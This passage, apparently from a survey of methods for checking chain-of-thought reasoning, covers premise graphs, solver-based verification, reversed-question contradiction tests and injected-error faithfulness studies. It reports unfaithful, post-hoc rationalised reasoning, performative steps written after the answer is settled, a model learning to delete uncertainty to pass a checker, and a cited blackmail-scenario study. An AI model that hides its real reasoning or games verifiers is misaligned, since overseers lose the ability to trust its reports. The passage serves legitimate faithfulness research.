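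In the pens example, "4 × 3 = 14" is an ordinary error and "14 + 5 = 19" is an accumulation error. The method can therefore catch the propagated error, which got a perfect score on both contradiction measures.

Checking a step against its premises depends on finding the right ones, because a sound step looks unsupported if a premise is missing. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on the harder MATH dataset. Using the premises it found raised its accuracy at classifying GSM8K steps from 69% to 80%. In chains with naturally occurring errors, the share of accumulation errors it recognised rose from 13% to 45%, while its accuracy on correct steps fell only from 96% to 94%.

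The change reduced accuracy more for smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K chains with the right answer fell from 92% to 65%, because it rejected many more sound steps. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with the error labels in five and with the premises in four.

### Translating the steps into logic

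The premise graph still relies on a language model to decide whether a step follows. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, give that decision to a solver, a program that determines by fixed rules whether a set of formulas can all be true. Their system processes each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it cannot do so after several attempts, the step is untranslatable.
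2. The solver checks whether the earlier formulas rule out the new one. If they do, the step is a contradiction.
3. The solver checks whether the earlier formulas imply the new one. If they do, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common knowledge. If the step still does not follow, it is ungrounded.

In the pen example, the formulas might be p = 12, n = 5 and t = p + n. The solver would then reject t = 20, because these formulas imply t = 17. A literal translation of "4 × 3 = 14" would fail immediately. Feng and colleagues call a chain valid only if every step follows, so the system would reject a chain containing this error whether later steps propagate it or correct it.

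Extra premises are necessary because people and models leave out obvious facts. In Feng and colleagues' main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the chain ends with the conclusion that he is at most 18 in 2023. The system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the conclusion follows.

The same example shows how easily a formula can fail to capture its intended meaning. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report a contradiction if the chain had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". But their premise says only that Charlie is at most 18, so he could still be 15 or younger. A solver given only these formulas would classify the claim as unsupported, not contradictory. To find a contradiction, it would also need a premise that puts Charlie's age above 15.

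Feng and colleagues tested the system on chains of thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA). The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Task | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passed chains | Correct answers, failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
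| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is strong evidence that the answer is right for the logic puzzles, but it adds little for the biomedical questions. A failure barely helps to identify wrong answers to the biomedical and tax questions, because the answers after failed chains were almost as accurate as the answers overall.

Many chains fail because natural reasoning goes beyond what the system can express or support. One chain of thought about taxes included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which the system could not translate because it states a possibility. When Feng and colleagues showed the model this problem, it deleted the remark and the chain passed. The remark was unnecessary here, but a model trained to pass such a check could learn to leave out statements of uncertainty.

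Most failed steps were ungrounded. In one puzzle, the chain reached the right answer but included the false claim that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. In the puzzle, the rabbit also eats the dog. The system labelled the claim ungrounded because it had not translated the fact about the rabbit into a formula the solver could use.

The solver's proof therefore depends on the translation and the added premises, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that either may be wrong. They had a judge model review the premises, and it accepted 84% of the common-knowledge premises for the tax questions. A chain can pass because of an assumption that a careful reader would reject.

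### Sound steps after the answer is settled

Each method supports a different claim about the text. A judge model gives a fallible assessment of whether the chain is coherent and fits the answer. A premise graph can trace a wrong conclusion back to the step where the error began. A solver can prove that the translated steps follow from the stated premises. All three could approve the sound pens chain even if the model had recalled 17 from memory and written the chain afterward.

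*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that this is a common problem. It examined about 168,000 steps at which the written reasoning did not match an internal signal of the model's commitment to an answer. In 58% of these cases, the signal had already settled and the model was still writing plausible steps that barely changed it, so open contradiction was not the typical failure. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers almost unchanged, while replacing other steps reduced it more.

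Santano calls consistency necessary but not sufficient for trusting a chain. However, a chain can be faithful without being consistent. If the model actually switched between 12 and 15 for the price of the pens, a chain containing both figures would accurately record an inconsistent process.

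## Contradictions across related questions

The classifiers, judges and solvers described so far evaluate one chain at a time, so they cannot detect whether the model would argue for the opposite conclusion if asked the reverse question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro contradicted itself about the lengths of two novels. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, it estimated about 800 pages for the first and about 700 for the second, and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*, it kept *House of Leaves* at 700 pages but put *The Great Hunt* at about 600, and answered yes again. Each answer follows from the steps in its chain, but the two answers cannot both be true.

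### Asking the question both ways

The novels come from a test by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote pairs of yes-or-no questions from 29 sets of facts, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the latitudes of towns. The two questions in each pair compare the same items in opposite order, so the answer to one is yes and the answer to the other is no. They chose fairly obscure items with clearly different values, and used a language model to discard any pair where giving the same answer to both questions could be defended. That left 4,834 pairs. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

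Arcuschin and colleagues call a pair unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. This means that at least 15 of its 20 answers are the same word.
2. Across all questions of that kind (for example, which of two books is longer), the model's answers lean at least five points away from an even split between yes and no.
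3. The question it does worse on is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

A model can pass a consistency check with wrong answers. If it always treats the shorter of two books as the longer one, it gets both questions about their lengths wrong, but its answers still agree with each other.

Arcuschin and colleagues later collected 100 responses per question for eight configurations with fairly low rates, to see how many of the pairs were flukes. The last column gives the share of the original pairs that still met the conditions.

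| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Still unfaithful at 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | – |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 68% |
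| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% | 72% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% | 100% |

Reasoning models did well, but more reasoning did not always improve the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs with the small thinking budget and about twelve with the large one. With the large budget, it less often declined to answer for lack of information and tended instead to invent a reason to answer yes or no. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

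### Bias, faulty recall or chance

Arcuschin and colleagues infer that a model often leans towards yes or no on a given kind of question before it starts to reason, and then writes a chain that supports that answer but never mentions the lean. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalization.

Chance alone explains the contradictions poorly. A model that tossed a coin for every response would meet the first condition on about 4% of pairs, but its answers would almost never lean by five points over the roughly 1,700 responses to each kind of question. The rate for GPT-4o mini also stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the randomness of its sampling changed. Chance still inflates the low rates, since about a quarter of the retested pairs no longer qualified.

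Ambiguous questions could distort the results more for models that rarely contradict themselves. One of the researchers checked 300 question pairs that had passed the ambiguity filter and judged about 2% of them ambiguous. That is too few to explain a contradiction rate of 13%, but it is higher than the total rate for DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% with earlier versions of the filter because they let through more ambiguous questions.

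Faulty recall is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. The wording of a question may affect which page counts the model recalls, and the model may then compare them just as its chain of thought describes. In that case, the chain would accurately record a comparison of incorrect figures. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not settled whether the answer or the facts come first, but they offer two arguments that the answer does.

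Models sometimes change their argument between related questions while keeping the facts the same. When asked whether one Californian ZIP code lies further west than another, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in one chain of thought that the codes rise from west to east. For the reversed question, it wrote that they rise from east to west. It answered yes both times. For the median model, only the argument changed in 18% of unfaithful pairs, which faulty recall of facts cannot explain. In another 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues find it suspicious that the facts in these pairs tended to be right for one question and wrong for the other. But the first condition for counting a pair as unfaithful selects for exactly that pattern, so it is weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

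The other argument comes from probes that Arcuschin and colleagues trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, taken while the model was still reading the prompt, to predict how often it would answer yes to each kind of question. On kinds of question left out of its training, the best probe explained about two-thirds of the variation. This suggests that part of the lean exists before the chain of thought begins. It doesn't show that the lean causes the answer, and the two-thirds figure is the best result from many layers and positions. It would also help to count the inconsistent pairs that go against the lean, which the third condition leaves out. If they were about as common as the others, random errors tied to the wording would be the better explanation.

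Wording can shift a model's answers when it writes no chain of thought. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked models for one-word answers about legal texts. GPT-4o chose between two named options in 3,394 English questions and picked the second 1,265 times. It rejected the first option 2,145 times when asked instead whether that option was correct, and 1,918 times when asked whether it disagreed with that option.

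Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English, regardless of what "no" means in the question. The last figure fits that poorly, because rejecting the option there meant answering "yes". A tendency to reject whatever the question suggests would explain all three figures. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

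### When ordinary errors look like contradictions

Many tests of linked questions count a set as consistent only if every answer in it is correct. This score falls quickly as sets get longer, even if the errors are unrelated. In *ChaosBench-Logic*, Thomas (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about physical and mathematical systems, with some questions grouped into dialogues of three to six turns. The models answered 88% to 94% of single questions correctly, but got every turn right in only 53% to 76% of dialogues.

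Thomas notes that a model with 92% accuracy and independent errors would complete 78% of three-turn dialogues (0.92³) and 61% of six-turn dialogues (0.92⁶) without error. All the results fall within the range expected from independent errors at each model's accuracy. Thomas suspects that models also drift in their view of a system from turn to turn. But if errors cluster in a few dialogues, more of the others are error-free, so clustering cannot explain a low score.

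Chance explains much less of the inconsistency in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), which tested models on 350 logic questions, each with four rewordings. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of the questions. If errors were independent and occurred at the original rate, that figure would have been about 95%.

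The errors were concentrated in certain rewordings. Putting a question in the passive voice did almost no harm, but replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining" cut the consistency rate to 72.4%. The second version is logically equivalent but harder to reason with, so the model may have been inconsistent without having any bias. Arcuschin and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because swapping two names shouldn't make a question much harder.

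Asking for a chain of thought barely helped GPT-5.4-mini, which rose to 61.7%. Turning on its built-in reasoning raised it to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with reasoning on, because its gains on some questions were offset by losses on those about "all" and "some". On those 250 questions, it answered "Cannot be determined" five times without reasoning and 119 times with it, all 119 of them wrong.

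### Putting twenty events in order

A pair of questions can reveal only a direct reversal. With three or more items, a model can contradict itself in a circle by saying that A came before B, B before C, and C before A. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for such circles by asking about every pair in a set, in both directions, which makes 380 questions for a set of 20 artworks.

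Their program draws an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer. It then arranges the items in a line that fits the answers reasonably well and counts the arrows that point backwards:

inconsistency score = R / (N(N − 1)/2)

R is the number of backward arrows and N is the number of items. A score of 0 means all the answers fit one order, although it may be the wrong order. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, because each pair would have an arrow in both directions. Finding the best order is too slow for large sets, so the program uses an approximation, which may overstate the inconsistency.

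| Model | Release dates of artworks | Births of older historical figures | Births of recent famous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

GPT-4o hardly ever contradicted itself about famous people such as Steve Jobs, but did so far more often about lesser-known people such as the Norman writer Wace. This suggests that unreliable recall is a major cause of contradictions. Supplying the facts in the prompt helped. Given the coordinates of 20 imaginary places, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini located every one correctly relative to the others.

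Lin and colleagues also found causes other than recall in the responses they read. Some models favoured "before" over "after", a bias similar to the one in the paired-question test. Others worked out the relation of B to A but did not reverse it when the question asked for the relation of A to B.

### Noticing that the premises conflict

A model may also receive contradictory information, which a good chain should point out. Lin and colleagues gave models 380 problems in which the stated positions of imaginary places could not all be true, and instructed them to output "INCONSISTENT" if they found a contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 15% of the problems and o4-mini in 99%.

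Much of this gap probably reflects how well the models can work out the positions. The table compares the detection rates with the models' error scores, averaged over the two compass axes, on similar problems without a contradiction.

| Model | Error score, consistent premises | Contradictions noticed |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 6.3% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 58.4% |
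| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.5% | 9.5% |

An error rate of 72.5% would be worse than guessing between east and west, so the middle column is safer to read as a ranking than as literal error rates. Still, a model that cannot follow the directions from one place to the next is unlikely to notice that they contradict each other. All 380 problems contained a contradiction, so the detection rates don't measure false alarms.

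*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) used a much easier deduction. Each problem states that X₀ is true and gives five rules: if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on up to X₅. It also states that X₂ is false, then asks whether X₅ is true. The sixteen open-weight models had to reply "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

The seven models trained to give short, direct answers scored between 0% and 0.3%. All seven had followed consistent chains of 128 rules without a mistake, so the length of the chains does not explain their low scores. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Moving the contradiction from the start of the prompt to the end raised some of their scores and lowered others.

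These scores are hard to compare with those for GPT-4o and o4-mini, because the prompt did not include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. "True" is a defensible reply, since X₅ does follow from the rules and, in classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. The program removed the reasoning before it read the answer, so a model that noted the conflict in its chain and then answered "True" would have failed. The near-zero scores may therefore partly reflect how the models understood the three labels. Islam and colleagues tested no closed frontier models.

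### Agreement among samples of one question

A different measure is how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question many times. People usually call this agreement self-consistency, and the most common answer often serves as the final one.

A model can answer each of two related questions consistently across samples and still contradict itself. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, whether one Indian film came out later than another, and also asked the reverse. It answered yes to one version 25 times out of 25 and to the other 23 times out of 25, so a majority vote would have returned yes to both, which is impossible. The model always dated one film to 1999 but placed the other, whose date it did not know, before or after 1999 depending on the question. It expressed some doubt in 32% of its thinking but never in its replies to the user.

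Asking the same question in different words is a slightly harder test than repeating it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tried this with six sizes of Qwen 3 and found that larger models gave more stable answers. Long chains also made answers more stable, though even these left considerable instability.

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) had four models solve 100 GSM8K problems with one, five and twenty chains per problem, and took the majority answer. To measure faithfulness, Mehta also asked the models to answer each problem without reasoning. A chain scored 1 if its answer differed from this direct answer and 0 if the two matched.

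| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74%, 74% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain with five chains. Mehta suggests that "overthinking" made Claude less accurate but more faithful. However, Claude's loss of accuracy is well within what chance could produce, and the extra chains are unlikely to explain the rise in its faithfulness score from 0.27 to 0.89. The model writes each chain independently, and the program scores each one separately against the direct answer, so adding chains should make the average more precise but leave it at about the same level. Something else probably differed between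 the runs, such as how the program extracted the answers.

Even a stable score of this kind would measure whether the chain changes the answer, which is closer to whether the model relies on the chain than to whether the chain is faithful. A chain that leads the model to abandon a correct direct answer scores 1, while a chain that accurately records the model's reasoning scores 0 if the model can solve the problem with or without it.

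## How an injected-error test is run and scored

Comparing a model's answers with and without a chain shows whether the chain makes a difference, but not which part of it does. An injected-error test is more specific, because the experimenter alters one step and leaves the question alone. On the pens problem it runs like this:

1. The model solves the problem and writes a chain: the pens cost 4 × 3 = 12, the notebook costs 5, and the total is 17.
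2. The experimenter chooses a step, here the first.
3. The experimenter writes an error into it: 4 × 3 = 14.
4. A program deletes everything after the error and gives the model the question, with the altered text as the start of the model's own reply.
5. The model continues from there to a final answer.
6. The program compares that answer with 17.

A model continues from whatever text its reply already contains, so a tester can put altered text there and have the model treat it as its own. Developers call this prefilling. For reasoning models, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes putting the text in the thinking section and leaving that section open, which gives the model a chance to recover. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that many closed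 frontier models do not allow prefilling. Open-weight models are therefore easier to test this way.

### The original experiment

The best-known version of the test comes from Lanham and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a model's reasoning was post-hoc and were not studying self-correction. They argued that if a mistake in the chain changes the answer, the model is probably not ignoring the chain.

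"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" describes four tests, two of which plant mistakes in the chain or cut it short. The third replaces the chain with rows of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had also found. The fourth rewords the chain, which left accuracy about the same, so it seemed unlikely that chains help because of hidden messages in their wording.

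One such test used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains per question, averaging four sentences each. A second model, without chat training, rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake. Its prompt included the question, the original sentence, and three examples of such rewrites. The chat model continued the chain from the mistaken sentence and was then asked, in a new turn, for the single most likely answer.

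In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of all Huhulians who have at least four. The original chain multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, so the model got 6%. That was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues offer this as an example of the model choosing the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the mistake would have appeared to have no effect even though the model had followed it to 6%. Multiple-choice options can therefore hide error propagation. Lanham and colleagues also estimate that at least 80% of the planted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may have tested nothing.

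### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues summarised the results for each task in one number. For each position of the mistake, they calculated how often the model gave the same answer as it had without the mistake. The score is the area above the curve of these percentages plotted against position. A high score means that the planted mistakes often changed the answer.

Suppose that a model has written 100 chains of four sentences. It keeps its original answer in 50 of them when the mistake is in the first sentence, 60 when it is in the second, 70 in the third and 80 in the fourth. The average is 65%. Treating the area as a plain average of the four points, the score is:

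1 − (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80)/4 = 0.35

Each chain length has its own curve, and the final score is an average weighted by how common each length is. For example, if 60% of chains have four sentences and score 0.35, and the other 40% have five sentences and score 0.45, the task's score is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.39. This score is roughly the share of planted mistakes that changed the answer.

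| Task | Subject | Planted-mistake score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic exam questions | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
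| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The mistakes changed about half of the answers on AQuA and 7% on ARC Easy. Scores were generally higher on tasks where the model did badly without a chain, which fits Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that it relied on the chain when it could not solve the problem otherwise. A chain can affect answers without improving them, so the accuracy gained from using one predicts the score less well. The chain raised accuracy by only one point on LogiQA and lowered it by almost five on HellaSwag, yet these tasks had the second and third highest scores.

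Some of the answers probably changed for reasons unrelated to the mistakes. The model's output was partly random, so continuing from an unaltered sentence would also have changed some answers, especially on AQuA, where the model was right less than half the time. The scores in the table don't correct for this. A better comparison would regenerate the chain from the same point without inserting a mistake, then subtract the answer changes that result.

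Researchers still use the score, sometimes in a modified form. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning that other models can follow, then used planted mistakes to check whether the training had made the reasoning more faithful. They plotted accuracy at 20% intervals along the chain, whereas Lanham and colleagues had plotted agreement with the original answer. The difference matters on difficult tasks, because questions the model would have got wrong anyway can add to the area over the accuracy curve. One of their models answered 31% of the questions on one benchmark correctly before training, so its area would be about 0.69 even if the planted mistakes had no effect, unless the calculation adjusted for the model's normal accuracy or left out the questions it got wrong.

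### Model size

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether larger models depend less on their chains. Planting mistakes for every model size would have taken too much computing, so they only compared each model's answers with and without a chain. This measure had ranked the tasks in much the same order as the planted mistakes. Their models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tasks, the largest model changed its answer less often without a chain than the 13-billion-parameter model did. On six tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, so the smallest models also seemed to depend less on their chains. In a separate experiment with addition problems, dependence fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier.

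Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and that a smaller model might be the better choice where faithful explanations matter. This finding is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns chat models from 2023 that wrote a few sentences before answering, not current reasoning models. They also acknowledged that they had no independent way of knowing how their models reasoned.

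### Dependence on the chain or plain accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three families of open models and found a problem with the measure. The smallest model, a Pythia with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without a chain on every ARC Easy question they tested. By Lanham and colleagues' reasoning, its chains were entirely post-hoc. But it got only 22.8% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, apparently because it picked the same letter every time. On TruthfulQA, where the right answer was always A in the original order, the same model scored 100% without a chain, but only 26% after they shuffled the options.

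To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues asked each question again without a chain, with the options shuffled, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

corrected score = share of answers unchanged by the chain / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

A higher score means less dependence on the chain. A model that always chooses A scores 1.0/1.0 = 1. A model that knows most of the answers and keeps 90% of them when it writes a chain scores about 0.90/0.25 = 3.6, because after shuffling, the right answer to a four-option question stays at the same letter about a quarter of the time. The correction moves the model that always chooses A from the top of the scale to near the bottom.

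The corrected score followed accuracy closely. R squared, the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, was 0.025 before the correction and 0.74 after it. Bentham and colleagues caution against using the rate of answer change to measure faithfulness, since a model's reasoning would then count as less faithful whenever the model became more accurate.

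Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. A model that can find the right answer wherever it appears will change its letter when the options move, which makes the divisor smaller and the score larger. An accurate model also tends to give the same answer with and without a chain because both answers are usually correct, and this contributes to the correlation with or without the correction. A model that is right 96% of the time in both conditions, as Lanham and colleagues' model was on ARC Easy, must give the same answer to at least 92% of the questions, however it reasons. Comparing the two answers therefore can't reveal much dependence on the chain in an accurate model.

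The objection most weakens the finding about model size. After the correction, the smallest Pythia models' apparent independence from their chains of thought largely disappeared. The larger Llama 2 models still depended less on their chains than the smaller ones did, but this may only be because they could already answer more of the questions without a chain.

Bentham and colleagues did not plant any mistakes, so their results do not directly apply to the range from 0.52 to 0.07. The planted-mistake test shares one of the weaknesses they found, because a model that always chooses A will keep its answer whatever the chain contains. But high accuracy does not limit the score in the same way, since a model that normally gets 96% of questions right could still follow every planted mistake to a wrong answer. The low score on ARC Easy is therefore evidence about how the model treated those mistakes,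 not just a restatement of its accuracy, though it doesn't show whether the model detected them.

### Who writes the chain and the error

Later studies changed most parts of the original design, including the text the model has to continue. Silver and colleagues had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution, asked Llama 3.1 405B to insert an error, and let each model finish its own altered opening. They also had all seven continue the same set of altered openings from another model, so that the models could be compared more directly. On GSM8K, accuracy differed by less than five percentage points between the two conditions for six of the models. The exception was QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, which reached the right answer 66.4% of the time from its own openings and 24.0% from the other model's. Its self-checking seemed to depend on text in its own style. A test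 that uses another model's chains may therefore underestimate how well some models correct themselves.

The error can come from a fixed rule. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) generally changed a number in the chain by one, two or three. They checked by hand that the wrong number would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it. Without this check, a correct answer might only mean that the changed number did not matter.

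A language model can write subtler errors. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes *Perturbed-Math-100*, a set of 100 competition problems. For each problem, GPT-4o mini wrote a step with exactly one error. Some errors were in calculation, such as a flipped sign, and others were in reasoning, such as a misapplied theorem.

Experimenters can also use errors that the tested model made itself. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) took wrong answers that models had given, cut them off at 10% intervals from 10% to 90% of their length, and measured how often a model could still reach the right answer from each point. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) distinguished errors written by a program from those made by the trained model,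 and cut the chain just after the first error. A model's own errors are closer to those in ordinary use, but the experimenter has less control over their type and position.

How much the source of the text matters may depend on the task. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the chains of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains had little effect on the decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. In mathematics, by contrast, the model carried on as though nothing had been inserted after 9% of the handwritten insertions and 32% of its own. Handwritten text may therefore be less of a problem in mathematical tests, where researchers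 plant most of their errors.

### The type and position of the error

Some errors are easier to repair because the correct value is readily available. Yee and colleagues tested GPT-4 with three kinds of error. A copying error misstates a number that appeared earlier, such as the price of a pen in the question. A calculation error gets a result wrong where it first appears, as in "4 × 3 = 14". A propagated calculation error repeats that wrong result, so the later text seems to confirm it. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones.

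The size of the error can matter too. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found almost no effect of size, but the largest change they compared was doubling a number and adding three, which is often less noticeable than adding 101.

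Jia and Mu ran the most detailed comparison of error types, using seven kinds on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Two kinds altered a number or an operation. The other five were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to the difficulty of the task, and only 0.8% to whether the error was numerical or verbal. These are averages over very different tasks, and they hide a large exception:

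| Error | Wrong answers, GSM8K | Wrong answers, hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The type of error made a difference of 46 percentage points on the hard arithmetic problems, but numerical errors did not have this advantage on logic and counting problems. A wrong number probably does the most harm when the model needs it and cannot easily recalculate it.

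The position of the error has a clearer effect. In Jia and Mu's tests, an error a quarter of the way through the chain led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for an error halfway through and 22.5% for one three-quarters of the way through. Part of the difference arises because more steps can build on an early error. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models were substantially less accurate when the first step was wrong. But the first step in that experiment was an altered version of the solution's final conclusion, so its content may have mattered as much as its position.

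### Continuing from the error or reading a finished chain

In most of these experiments, the model has to continue from the error. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used the main alternative, in which the model receives a complete chain with errors in its first, middle or last third and only has to give the answer. This measures how the model uses a finished text, but gives it little opportunity to write a correction. The unaltered steps may also contradict the error, and a closing line that states the answer can affect the model's response more than everything before it.

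Garcia also recommends asking each question without a chain. If the model does just as well from the question alone, an answer that stays the same after errors are injected is no evidence about how the model uses the chain.

A model made to continue can still return to the question at any point, because the question is part of its input. It would have to do so to correct a wrongly copied price. Jia and Mu argue that making the model continue avoids this difficulty because the model cannot work out the answer afresh from the question, as it could if a new turn asked for it, but that seems too strong. Garcia's control is therefore useful for both designs.

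### Which questions count

Many experimenters first run the model without planted errors and keep only the questions it answers correctly. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a planted error caused a wrong answer. Jia and Mu kept 7,691 of 11,390 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. Yee and colleagues also read the chains and discarded any with invalid reasoning.

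This filter removes more questions from hard tasks than from easy ones. Gemma answered 86.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly, but only 57.9% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu note that the model could probably only just answer the hard questions that remain. Some correct answers may also have been lucky, so that almost any change to the chain could have made them wrong. Both effects could make planted errors look more harmful on hard tasks. Jia and Mu therefore rely more on comparisons within a benchmark, such as those between subjects in MMLU, though the filter can affect these too.

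Silver and colleagues did not filter the questions, and compared the model's accuracy after a planted error with its accuracy without one. QwQ solved 95.2% of the GSM8K problems without a planted error and 66.4% with one in the opening of its own reasoning, which is about 70% of its usual accuracy.

### Answer change and recovery

Most later studies report one of two rates. The answer-change rate is the share of trials in which the final answer differs from the one the model gave before the error. The recovery rate is the share in which the final answer is correct despite the error.

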